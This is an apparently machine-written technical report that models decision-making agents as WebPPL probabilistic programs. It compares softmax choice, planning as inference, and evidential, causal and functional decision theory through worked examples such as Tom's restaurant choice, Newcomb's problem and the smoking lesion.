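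Conditioning also distorts the agent's beliefs about outcomes. Spectacular meals contribute 596 of the Italian restaurant's weight of 838. Given that Tom goes there, the flat program therefore assigns a probability of 71% to a spectacular meal and about one in a hundred million to a bad one, though the true probability of each is 20%. The error grows with repeated visits: over three nights at the Italian restaurant, the true chance of at least one bad meal is 49%, but in the flat posterior it is still close to zero. Levine describes the agent as acting as if it could influence the world's randomness as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty that grows with the deviation from the true probabilities.

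*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. But the inference is correct; it computes what Tom probably did given that things went superbly, which is a poor guide to what he should do.

Levine's repair is to look for the distribution over episodes that comes closest to the posterior among those with the true transition probabilities. Only the policy is free to vary. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the nearest member of a restricted family. Because the transition terms cancel, the policy that comes closest is the one that maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its own choices, a measure of how random they are. The solution is

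Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. With a single step, Q is just expected utility and π is the softmax rule with alpha = 1, so Tom is back to choosing the French restaurant 89% of the time. The repair has put the inner query back.

Levine finds the repair "a bit unsatisfying", since it departs from plain conditioning. Nested queries express it naturally, because the programmer decides which random choices the outer weights can affect. The repair depends on holding the transitions fixed. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers a variational family that leaves them free, and the solution still shifts probability towards high-value next states.

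Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, have a formula that covers both programs. They give each node of a decision tree its own parameter β and value the node at (1/β) log E[exp(βU)]. At a node where the agent chooses, β measures how reliably it picks the best option. Where chance decides, β measures optimism:

| β for chance | Value of Italian | Value of French |
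|---|---|---|
| limit as β → −∞ (expects the worst) | −10 | −10 |
| limit as β → 0 (expected utility) | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| limit as β → ∞ (expects the best) | 8 | 8 |

The nested program uses alpha for Tom's choice and the limit as alpha goes to zero for the random quality of the chef's cooking. The flat program uses alpha for both, as if Tom also chose how well the chef cooks.

### Which kind of inference is planning?

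Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different computations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares them. Marginal inference, which is what `Infer` does, sums over all runs. MAP inference finds the single most probable run. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over random outcomes. None of these is exactly right for planning when outcomes are random. Marginal MAP comes closest of the usual methods, but it fixes every action in advance, so later actions can't depend on what happens.

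They show that each method maximises the same score plus a different entropy term, and that planning has an entropy term of its own. It counts the randomness of the next state given the current state and action, and leaves out the randomness of the actions. The resulting method searches over policies, which can react, and its objective is

(1/λ) log max_π E[exp(λR)]

where R is total reward and λ sets the appetite for risk. On Tom's numbers, λ = 1 still picks the Italian restaurant. The choice switches to French once λ drops below about 0.35, and as λ approaches zero the objective becomes ordinary expected reward. Choosing the right type of inference lets the agent react to luck, but removing its taste for gambles also requires a small λ.

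In 5,000 small random problems, an approximate version of planning inference did best when the world was very random, while exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when it was nearly predictable. In another test, the agent could accept a penalty so that the task required less reacting. A marginal MAP planner accepted the penalty and earned 0.33, while planning inference earned 1. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, also found that policies beat fixed plans when transitions were random. Their method adds terms that favour gathering information, which ordinary planning as inference doesn't reward.

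In longer problems, the entropy term favours actions that lead to further choices, even with the transitions held fixed. In another of Tolpin's examples, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other gives no reward but has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the same choice. A softmax over the two complete policies, worth 1 and 0, takes the reward with probability 0.73. Levine's version takes it with probability only 0.55, because each return allows another random choice, which adds entropy. In code, the agent that chooses between policies memoises its action, while Levine's draws a new one at each visit.

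### What the randomness stands for

A perfectly rational Tom would always choose the French restaurant, but a softmax Tom chooses the Italian one 11% of the time. Modellers disagree about what that 11% represents.

Psychologists often treat the randomness in softmax choice as error. Suppose Tom adds a random amount to his estimate of each restaurant and goes to the one with the higher total. If these amounts are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, his choices obey the softmax formula exactly, a result that Ortega and Braun credit to the economist Daniel McFadden. This fits the finding that the monkeys' choices of juice varied more when the offers were close. The rule is also convenient because choice probabilities change smoothly with utilities, which helps algorithms that infer utilities from choices. Franke and Degen add a more modest defence: since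 softmax is a maximum-entropy distribution, it suits a modeller who wants to assume as little as possible about the noise.

However, treating the errors as independent distorts the predicted choices when some options are duplicates. Suppose an identical French restaurant opens next door to the first. The weights are now 200, 200 and 25, and Tom's visits to the Italian restaurant fall from 11% to 6%, although he has no new kind of dinner to choose from. A modeller can avoid this by splitting the original prior for French food between the two French restaurants, but the formula doesn't identify which options count as duplicates.

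Random noise also can't capture systematic failures like the smoker's. Someone can be far from optimal in one part of life without behaving randomly everywhere, so a single alpha per person is too crude. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests that noise in close cases may also come from people who can't compare the options and pick at random only because someone demands an answer.

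Ortega and Braun propose instead that the randomness reflects the cost of thinking. Their agent starts with default choice probabilities p₀ and pays to move away from them. It picks the new probabilities p that maximise

Σₐ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / p₀(a))

The second sum measures how much information the decision takes. The solution is p₀(a) exp(βU(a)), rescaled to sum to one, which is the softmax rule with an action prior. For Tom, with β = 1 and a uniform prior, always going to the French restaurant gives a utility of 5.3 minus an information penalty of 0.69, leaving 4.61. Softmax gives an average utility of 5.07 minus a penalty of 0.35, leaving 4.72, the maximum. On this account his occasional Italian dinners are rational, because eliminating them would raise the penalty by more than it raised his average utility.

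This gives alpha a meaning, and the logarithm follows from a few assumptions, chiefly that the costs of successive steps add up. The link to actual thinking is weaker. Ortega and Braun compare β to the number of options an agent samples before taking the best one. If Tom thought of a restaurant at random three times and kept the best, he would choose the Italian one 1/8 of the time, close to the softmax figure. But he would choose it just as often if the French restaurant were only slightly better, whereas a softmax agent would then choose the Italian one more often.

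There is also a risk of regress, because working out the ideal amount of thought is harder than solving the original problem. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent searches until its resources run out, and that the formula is an observer's description of the result, not something the agent solves. The same reply has to apply to the WebPPL agent, which computes both expected utilities exactly before choosing at random between the restaurants, although it could take the maximum at that point with almost no extra computation.

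Economists have a similar theory, rational inattention, in which information about one's options is costly to acquire. The usual cost measure again leads to a softmax-like rule, but the evidence for that measure is mixed. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) generalises the measure with a shape parameter, which is −1 in the standard case, and estimates it at around 3 for experimental subjects. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) uses the standard measure but acknowledges that it is contested and that the cost may depend on how hard the options are to tell apart.

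The remaining view is that Tom's preferences are themselves random. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) argue that modellers should start from stochastic preferences and derive rewards from them. Tom's 89% tendency towards French food would then be a basic fact about him, with no mistake to explain. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) supports softmax with axioms that only softmax satisfies, and interprets the entropy bonus as the value of being free to choose. Tom's soft value V is 5.42, slightly more than the 5.3 he would get if someone sent him to the French restaurant.

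This view suits people who like variety, or whose tastes change from day to day. It suits Tom in the example less well, because his utilities already measure how much he values each meal, and by that measure every Italian dinner loses him 2.1 in expected utility. The second French restaurant is also awkward for this view, because it would raise V to about 6.05 even though Tom could not eat any better than before.

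All three accounts can produce the same choice probabilities, so a record of Tom's dinners can't show which one is right. The difference matters to a friend who books a table for him. If the Italian dinners are errors, the friend should always book the French restaurant. The same holds if they result from the effort of thinking, because the friend has already done the thinking. There is a case for sometimes booking the Italian restaurant only if the Italian dinners express Tom's taste.

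## When agent code is evidential and when it is causal

In the source file of the textbook that StampyAI reprints, a comment beside Tom's first inference program, which conditions on pizza, reads "address evidential vs causal decision theory?" The comment does not appear on the finished page, and the chapter never returns to the question. The chapter's description of the method could fit either theory, since Tom imagines observing the pizza and then infers which action caused it.

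EDT weights each hidden state by its probability given the action, while CDT weights it by its prior probability. `Infer`, `condition` and `factor` can compute either one. Which one a program computes depends on where the programmer puts the action, and in particular on whether the code links the action to the hidden state.

### One world, four agents

A small example shows the differences. The example, its numbers and the calculations are original to this report. The agent can't see a fact L, which is true with probability 0.2. The agent can go or stay, and the outcome is success (1) or failure (0).

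```
var f = function(L, a) {
  var p = L ? (a === 'go' ? 0.7 : 0.8)
            : (a === 'go' ? 0.1 : 0.2);
  return flip(p) ? 1 : 0;
};
var tendency = function(L) {
  return flip(L ? 0.8 : 0.05) ? 'go' : 'stay';
};
```

Going lowers the chance of success by 0.1 whether or not L is true, and L raises it by 0.6. The function `tendency` records how agents of this kind behave. Most go when L is true, and few go when it is false. Overall, 20% go. L is true for 80% of those who go and 5% of those who stay.

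**Passing the action in.** The simplest way to evaluate an action is to hand it to a function as a fixed input.

```
var causalValue = function(a) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var L = flip(0.2);
    return f(L, a);
  }));
};
```

The line that draws L doesn't use `a`, so L keeps its prior probability of 0.2 whichever action the agent considers. Going is worth 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, and staying is worth 0.32. This is the CDT formula, and the agent stays without ever calling `tendency`.

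**Conditioning on the action.** One extra line makes the agent evidential.

```
var evidentialValue = function(a) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var L = flip(0.2);
    condition(tendency(L) === a);
    return f(L, a);
  }));
};
```

The query now draws L, draws the action that such an agent would take, and discards the run unless that action is `a`. L is true in 80% of the runs kept for "go", so going is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Staying is worth 0.23, so the agent goes.

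The result depends heavily on `tendency`, even in ordinary choices. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. Suppose the stranger is there one time in a thousand, and she takes the $1 only when he is. For taking the $1 bill, `evidentialValue` returns $1,000 and `causalValue` returns about $2.

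A defender of EDT would object that the agent can see whether the stranger is there, and should condition on that too. But once she has seen that he isn't there, no run remains in which she takes the $1. The programmer can restore some of these runs by making her grab the wrong bill one time in a hundred, and the $1 bill is then correctly valued at $1.

This works only if the slip is harmless. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a good deal to be reset, so the action can look worse than it is.

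**Conditioning on success.** Sally's program and Tom's pizza program condition on the outcome instead. Here is that design with L included:

```
Infer(function() {
  var L = flip(0.2);
  var a = tendency(L);
  condition(f(L, a) === 1);
  return a;
});
```

As before, each action has weight P(a) P(success | a). The second factor is what `evidentialValue` computes, but the first is the action's base rate. Going has weight 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.116 and staying has 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.184, so the query returns "stay" 61% of the time. This program returns "stay" more often because most agents stay, whereas a causal agent would also stay but for a different reason.

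For Sally, requiring more successes eventually outweighed any habit. Repeating the condition here has a stranger effect, because the program draws L only once per run:

| Successes required | Probability of "go" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.22 |

Runs with several successes are mostly runs in which L is true, and agents usually go in those, so the program first shifts towards going. With still more successes, L is true in nearly all the remaining runs. The only difference left is that staying succeeds 80% of the time and going 70%, so the program shifts back towards staying. If the program instead drew a new L conditional on the action for each success, the weights would be P(a) P(success | a)ⁿ, and the program would favour the evidential choice for large enough n.

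**Sharing one decision.** The last program treats the decision as a single memoised call, which any part of the world may read.

```
Infer(function() {
  var decide = mem(function() {
    return uniformDraw(['go', 'stay']);
  });
  var choice = decide();
  var eu = expectation(Infer(function() {
    var L = flip(decide() === 'go' ? 0.8 : 0.05);
    return f(L, decide());
  }));
  factor(alpha * eu);
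  return choice;
});
```

L now depends on the decision, which makes sense if L is a prediction by someone who has studied how the agent decides. Going is worth 0.58 and staying 0.23, the same as for the evidential agent. If L were a gene, its line would be `flip(0.2)` again, since the decision doesn't affect the agent's genes, and going would be worth 0.22 and staying 0.32. The programmer can treat predictions and genes differently within one program, even though both may have the same correlation with the action.

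The line that defines `choice` makes the draw in the outer query, before the inner query starts. Without this line, the first call to `decide` would happen inside the inner query, which would average over both decisions and give them the same value.

| Program | Value of going | Value of staying | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action passed in | 0.22 | 0.32 | stay |
| Condition on the action | 0.58 | 0.23 | go |
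| Shared decision, L reads it | 0.58 | 0.23 | go |
| Shared decision, L ignores it | 0.22 | 0.32 | stay |

The program that conditions on success isn't in the table because it gives no value to either action, only a probability of choosing it.

### Functional decision theory

The shared-decision program resembles functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both evidential and causal decision theory. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. Anything else that computes the same function, such as a twin or an accurate model of the agent, changes along with the choice.

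Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but neither could show anything else unless it malfunctioned. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes more than cause and effect, but not every correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, for example, painting one green doesn't change the other's color.

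Formally, an FDT agent picks the action a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is the utility of the outcome, P gives the agent's probabilities, x is what the agent has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what. CDT would use do(Act = a), which changes only the agent's own physical act. FDT changes the output of the decision function, and the act follows from that output. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky) had earlier extended causal networks in much the same way, by representing the decision-maker as one of several correlated computations.

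The graph G is the weak point. A function that outputs "go" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so asking what would happen if it output "stay" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for answering such questions. They assume somebody supplies the graph, and they say that finding it from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The shared-decision program has the same gap, because it relies on the programmer having already decided which lines call `decide`.

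The published program most similar to this one is in *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026). It represents the world as a function that takes a policy as input and calls `policy()` wherever the agent's decision matters. The agent tries every policy and keeps the one with the highest return value. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, both players' moves come from calls to `policy()`, so "always cooperate" scores 10 and "always defect" scores −5, although defecting against a cooperator would score 20.

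That code doesn't use memoisation, and doesn't need it for fixed policies. But if the policy tosses a coin, two separate calls toss two coins, so the four combinations of moves are equally likely and the average payoff is 1.25. If the call is memoised, both players use the same toss and the average payoff is 2.5. Memoising a random decision means assuming that the twin shares the agent's randomness as well as its reasoning, which is a strong assumption about most twins.

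In the essay, a CDT agent has one extra line after the call to `policy()`, which overwrites the agent's move but leaves the predictor's copy unchanged. The essay compares this to a cosmic ray that flips a bit at the last moment, unforeseen by the predictor. On this view, defenders of CDT and FDT disagree about the world program, and each is right about the world they describe. This explains the difference in the code well, but it is less persuasive as a defence of FDT, because a causal decision theorist can accept that the prediction will almost certainly match the move and still hold that the agent should compare moves with the prediction held fixed. Philosophers also dispute the standard by which FDT wins. The review *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that agents who choose irrationally can end up richer when a situation rewards them for it.

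### When the choice of program makes no difference

Argument passing and conditioning on the action often give identical values. The following proof is original, though each step is standard. Suppose a program meets three conditions:

- it draws the action independently of L;
- it gives every action a probability above zero;
- the action affects only what the code computes from it, and L is not among those things.

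Independence means that P(L and a) = P(L) P(a), so

P(L | a) = P(L) P(a) / P(a) = P(L)

Substituting this into the evidential value gives

Σ_L P(L | a) E[f(L, a)] = Σ_L P(L) E[f(L, a)]

The right-hand side is the causal value, which completes the proof. The line `condition(tendency(L) === a)` still discards runs, but it discards the same share for every value of L, so rescaling restores the original distribution over L.

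When L doesn't depend on the decision, the shared-decision program draws L from its prior, as argument passing does. The program that conditions on success gives each action a weight of P(a) times the common value, so it ranks the actions in the same order as the other programs if the action prior is uniform.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general condition for EDT, CDT and FDT to agree. Apart from the decision function itself, everything that correlates with the act must do so because the act causes it. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the columns of a decision table are states of the world that ought to be independent of the agent's acts. Requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, and requiring only causal independence leads to CDT. An independent draw of L satisfies both requirements.

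When the action does depend on L, subtracting one value from the other shows how far apart they are:

evidential value − causal value = Σ_L [P(L | a) − P(L)] E[f(L, a)]

When L is either true or false, this is the change in the probability of L multiplied by what L is worth. In the example, L is worth 0.6. Going raises the probability of L by 0.6, which adds 0.36 to the evidential value of going. Staying lowers the probability by 0.15, which takes 0.09 from the evidential value of staying. Together these shifts give going an advantage of 0.45, far more than the 0.1 lost by going.

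A much weaker correlation would also have been enough. The evidential agent goes whenever P(L | go) exceeds P(L | stay) by more than 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 percentage points. If the utility of L were a thousand times the utility lost by going, the threshold would be a tenth of a percentage point. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues say that a predictor need be only slightly better than random when the stakes are high enough. They suggest that employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy, or spouses judging each other's faithfulness, may already predict well enough.

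Tom and Sally satisfy all three conditions, since nothing hidden influences what they do. The textbook's Monty Hall exercise does contain a hidden state. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with a goat behind it, and the contestant may switch to the last door. The agent's code draws "switch" or "stay" with equal probability, and a separate inner query draws the position of the prize. Switching wins with probability 2/3 whether or not the programmer conditions on the action, because the draw carries no information about the prize.

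The textbook's softmax agent passes the action to `expectedUtility` as an argument, so it is causal in form. But an evidential version would behave identically in all of these examples. The code therefore does not settle the question in the comment, and a programmer who copies the code into a world with a predictor or a common cause will have to answer it.

### The same operations on a causal graph

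MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort decision theories by what each one does to a diagram of the problem. In an ordinary causal graph, each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct causal influence. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision D is called the decision rule, D̃. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from D̃ to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor knows what sort of agent it is dealing with, but no arrow runs from D itself to the prediction.

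A program has the same two levels. The function `decide` is a mechanism, and the value it returns on a particular call is an ordinary variable. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss probabilistic programs, so the right-hand column below is an inference from their formulas.

| Theory | What the agent evaluates | In code |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given D = d and the observations] | add a condition on the returned value |
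| CDT | E[U given do(D = d) and the observations] | overwrite the returned value at one call |
| FDT | E[U given do(D̃ = d̃)] | replace the function wherever anything calls it |

Conditioning on success is missing here too. It conditions on U and infers D, whereas every theory in the table fixes something about the decision and infers U.

FDT differs from CDT in two ways on this account. An FDT agent chooses a rule rather than a single action, and it doesn't condition on what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination updatelessness. The agent also counts logical consequences as if they were causal. Since the two features are separate, either can occur without the other, which gives six theories:

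| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version, the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing, and the predictor has put it there only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it. A programmer can handle this by giving the memoised call an input, so that `decide('full')` and `decide('empty')` are two stored values. The predictor reads the first even if the box turns out to be empty. An updateless agent picks both values before it takes the contents of the box into account. MacDermott and colleagues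 recommend defining such problems this way, with the prediction depending on the rule. If it depended on the decision itself, each would have to be computed before the other, and the program would never finish.

The last column shows why choosing a rule isn't enough for cooperation. The agent and its twin have the same source code, which compiles into the same policy for both. An updateless CDT agent imagines changing what its own code compiled into, while the twin's policy stays the same. An FDT agent imagines that the source compiles differently everywhere. In a program, the difference is whether the two players call one function or each call their own copy. Both designs can produce identical moves on every run, so watching the players wouldn't reveal which design is right.

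The theories also differ in the data an agent would need to learn its probabilities. An EDT agent can learn by watching how similar agents fare. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns actions that no predictor could have foreseen. Nobody knows what experiment would supply an FDT agent with its probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems whose definition philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion.

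In the shared-decision program, for example, nothing in the code influences the draw inside `decide`, so conditioning on its value has the same effect as setting it. The program therefore implements updateless EDT as much as it implements FDT.

### Does conditioning make every agent evidential?

There is a simple argument that all of these agents must be evidential. They choose by running `Infer`, which computes conditional probabilities, and conditional probabilities distinguish EDT from CDT. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, nearly supply the mathematics for this argument. They build an algebra of random processes with constraints, relate it to programming languages that can condition on exact values, and use it to formalise EDT. They leave CDT's interventions for later work.

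The argument leaves out what the program conditions on. `causalValue` uses `Infer` but conditions on nothing. A softmax agent built on it adds a `factor`, but this only reweights the actions after the inner query has evaluated each one using the prior over L. Even a program that conditions on success ranks actions as CDT does if the action is independent of L and has a uniform prior. Conditioning makes an agent meaningfully evidential only if the code already correlates the action with a hidden variable.

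Di Lavore and Román's wording shows how easily the two kinds of condition get mixed up. They say informally that EDT prescribes the action "we *observe to have done* in the best possible outcome", which describes conditioning on success. Their formal definition instead conditions on each action in turn and compares average utilities, as `evidentialValue` does. The two methods favor different actions in the example with L, because an agent who succeeded most probably stayed, but average utility is higher conditional on going.

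Di Lavore and Román also find that EDT takes one box when both boxes are transparent, while MacDermott and colleagues find that it takes two. Both papers condition on the action. The results differ because Di Lavore and Román compare the actions without first fixing what the agent has seen, so their agent matches updateless EDT in the table above.

Tolpin and Dobkin also object to conditioning on a goal. They call it a common mistake to condition on a future event as if it were a present observation, and connect this to Newcomb's paradox. In their example, Alice wants to meet Bob, each of them favours the first of two bars 55% of the time, and conditioning on a meeting sends her there only 60% of the time. They are right that she should always go to the first bar, but Bob's choice in this version is independent of Alice's, so she would go there every time under both EDT and CDT. Her mistake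 is to match probabilities and let her habits influence the choice, which has little to do with Newcomb's paradox.

A better objection, from the evidential side, is that if real agents go more often when L is true, a programmer who writes `uniformDraw(['go', 'stay'])` has left out a fact about them, and this omission makes the agent look causal. A causal decision theorist would answer that the draw only lists the options, and that the agent's tendencies are irrelevant to what each option would bring about. WebPPL favours neither reading. The programmer sets the decision theory by placing the action upstream of L, downstream of it, or outside the query. The Python code that Leike and Everitt wrote for the paper on sequential decisions separates the decision theory from the world model. Its value functions take the probabilities that describe the world as an input, so the same world model can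 be used for a causal agent or an evidential one.

Argument passing doesn't guarantee a causal agent, however. Suppose a programmer has never heard of L, watches a large number of agents, and writes down how often each action succeeded:

```
var outcome = function(a) {
  return flip(a === 'go' ? 0.58 : 0.23) ? 1 : 0;
};
```

The two numbers now include the correlation with L, so an agent that passes its action to this function will go, as an evidential agent would. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that folding the hidden state into the randomness of the world never affects an EDT agent that conditions on its next action, but can change what a CDT agent does. They add that nobody has a general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

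They trace the ambiguity back to Leonard Savage's classic theory of choice, in which each action comes with a distribution over outcomes. The theory doesn't specify whether to obtain that distribution by conditioning or by intervening. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) likewise observes that action symbols in decision theory serve only as indices that distinguish one probability function from another. An argument to a WebPPL function is the same kind of index.

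Whether Tom's code is evidential or causal depends on where his table of meals came from. The table gives the French restaurant a 5% chance of a bad dinner. If that figure comes from people who chose to eat there, and who tend to go on nights when they know the good chef is working, passing "french" as an argument gives Tom the evidential value. If it comes from diners sent there at random, the same code gives him the causal value.

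## The smoking lesion and other common causes as programs

If Tom's figures come from diners who chose for themselves, whatever influenced their choice may also have influenced their dinner. The smoking lesion, which causes cancer and inclines people to smoke, is an extreme case of this problem.

### The lesion program

Suppose one person in five has the lesion. Among people with the lesion, 90% smoke and 80% get cancer; among those without it, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has a utility of −100. These numbers are invented for illustration.

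```
var outcome = function(lesion, act) {
  var cancer = flip(lesion ? 0.8 : 0.05);
  return (act === 'smoke' ? 10 : 0) - (cancer ? 100 : 0);
};
var habit = function(lesion) {
  return flip(lesion ? 0.9 : 0.2) ? 'smoke' : 'abstain';
};
var evidential = function(act) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var lesion = flip(0.2);
    condition(habit(lesion) === act);
    return outcome(lesion, act);
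  }));
};
```

The call `evidential('smoke')` keeps only the runs in which the person smokes, which are 34% of all runs. The lesion is present in 0.18 / 0.34 = 53% of these, but in only 3% of the runs in which the person abstains. Deleting the `condition` line gives the causal version, which passes the act in as an argument and leaves the probability of the lesion at 20%.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
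| Probability of cancer, conditioning on the act | 0.447 | 0.073 |
| Evidential value | −34.7 | −7.3 |
| Probability of cancer, passing the act in | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Causal value | −10 | −20 |

The evidential agent abstains and the causal agent smokes. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for cases like this, which is to hold fixed, as a hypothesis, a feature that matters to the outcome and correlates with the act but isn't caused by it. For people with the lesion, smoking is worth −70 and abstaining −80. For people without it, smoking is worth 5 and abstaining −5. Smoking is better by 10 either way, so by this test the evidence from the act is misleading.

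A programmer can accidentally remove the problem by replacing `habit(lesion)` with `uniformDraw`, which Tom and Sally both used to draw their actions. Smokers and abstainers are then equally likely to have the lesion, so both versions return −10 and −20, and the evidential agent smokes too.

Di Lavore and Román come close to this in their own model of the problem, in which a gene causes cancer and a desire to smoke. They call the correlation between the desire and actual smoking "implicit in the statement of the problem", but a programmer has to encode it explicitly. One way is to follow their program for Newcomb's problem, which draws the action uniformly and then conditions on the prediction being correct. If we draw the act uniformly here and condition on the desire matching it, we get −34.7 and −7.3 again.

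### Where the lesion can enter the agent

The function `habit` is hardly an agent, because it goes directly from the lesion to smoking without evaluating any payoffs. For the problem to be about choice, the lesion has to affect a program that does evaluate payoffs, which it could do through the action prior, the utilities or the reasoning.

A bias in the action prior is the smallest change:

```
var biasedAgent = function(lesion, value) {
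  return Infer(function() {
    var act = flip(lesion ? 0.9 : 0.2) ? 'smoke' : 'abstain';
    factor(0.1 * value(act));
    return act;
  });
};
```

This is a softmax agent with alpha = 0.1, and `value` is either the causal or the evidential function. The agent starts from the old smoking rates, and the payoffs then shift them. With causal values, 96% of people with the lesion smoke, as do 40% of people without it. With evidential values, the figures are 37% and 1.6%. The agent's beliefs and desires are the same with or without the lesion, so it can't learn anything about its health by examining them.

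The lesion could instead change what the agent enjoys. Suppose it makes people like smoking, and people nearly always do what they like:

```
var knowsTaste = function(act) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var lesion = flip(0.2);
    var likes = flip(lesion ? 0.9 : 0.2);
    condition(likes);
    var follows = flip(0.99);
    var done = (likes === follows) ? 'smoke' : 'abstain';
    condition(done === act);
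    return outcome(lesion, act);
  }));
};
```

People who like smoking get a utility of 10 from it, and the rest would rather not smoke. People act against their taste 1% of the time, so every act has some probability. The line `condition(likes)` represents an agent who knows that they like smoking. Knowing this raises the probability of the lesion to 53%, and the agent's choice doesn't change it. Smoking has an expected utility of −34.7 and abstaining −44.7, so the evidential agent smokes.

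Finally, the lesion could damage the reasoning. In this version it stops the agent from acting on the payoffs at all:

```
var impairedAgent = function(lesion, value) {
  var alpha = lesion ? 0 : 1;
  return Infer(function() {
    var act = uniformDraw(['smoke', 'abstain']);
    factor(alpha * value(act));
    return act;
  });
};
```

People with the lesion toss a coin to decide whether to smoke. The others nearly always choose the option they think is better, so smoking is a sign of the lesion if they prefer to abstain and a sign of its absence if they prefer to smoke. The usual problem statement specifies only that the lesion makes people more inclined to smoke, which could describe any of these programs.

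### The tickle defence

The program `knowsTaste` contains an old defence of evidential decision theory. A "tickle" is a feeling that reliably signals the hidden state. Once the agent has noticed it, the act carries no further information about that state. Statisticians say that the tickle screens off the state from the act:

P(lesion | tickle, act) = P(lesion | tickle)

As Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a thoughtful agent always has a tickle of a special kind, namely knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Applied to the lesion, the argument runs:

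1. The lesion makes a rational person smoke only by giving them beliefs and desires that make smoking look best.
2. The agent believes this.
3. The agent knows what its own beliefs and desires are when it chooses.
4. So, given what the agent knows, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion.
5. So the evidential and causal values are equal, and the agent smokes.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, gave a version of the defence that doesn't need a common cause. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, and Jeffrey thought that by then it has already taken into account whatever its act could reveal. Ahmed discusses the defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), right after medical cases in a chapter on realistic examples.

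The first premise is true of the taste program but false of the other two. The biased agent has the same motives with or without the lesion, and the impaired agent fails to act on its motives. If either agent could notice its bias or impairment, that would serve as a tickle, but knowing its beliefs and desires isn't enough.

The third premise is also doubtful because people often misjudge their motives. In the online discussion *The Smoking Lesion*, one participant imagines that the lesion produces a desire strong enough to make people smoke. Everyone can feel some desire, but people find out whether theirs was strong enough only by whether they smoke, so a mild craving is weak evidence about whether they have the lesion.

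The taste program can show how much self-knowledge the defence needs. Suppose the agent's impression of its own taste is right 95% of the time, and the impression is that it likes smoking:

```
condition(flip(0.95) === likes);
```

With this line in place of `condition(likes)`, smoking is worth −34.7 and abstaining −10.6, so the evidential agent abstains again. Its act matches its taste 99% of the time, but its impression of that taste is right only 95% of the time, so the act is the better evidence. The agent would smoke only if its impression were right at least 99.8% of the time, approximately. If people went against their taste one time in five, 95% would be just enough. So the more consistently agents act on their desires, the more accurately they must know those desires for the defence to work.

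Huttegger thinks the larger gap is in the account of deliberation. Eells's basic argument leaves open whether the agent needs to know its initial attitudes or those it reaches by thinking. If acts and hidden states are correlated, leaning towards an act changes the agent's beliefs about the state, which changes the expected utilities and, in turn, how strongly the agent leans towards the act. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that this loop doesn't reliably make the two theories agree, even under Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions. Huttegger changes one of those assumptions and finds that the theories agree in more cases. They conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its decisions. This fits the programs here quite well, because the biased and impaired agents both expect something other than their judgement to influence what they do.

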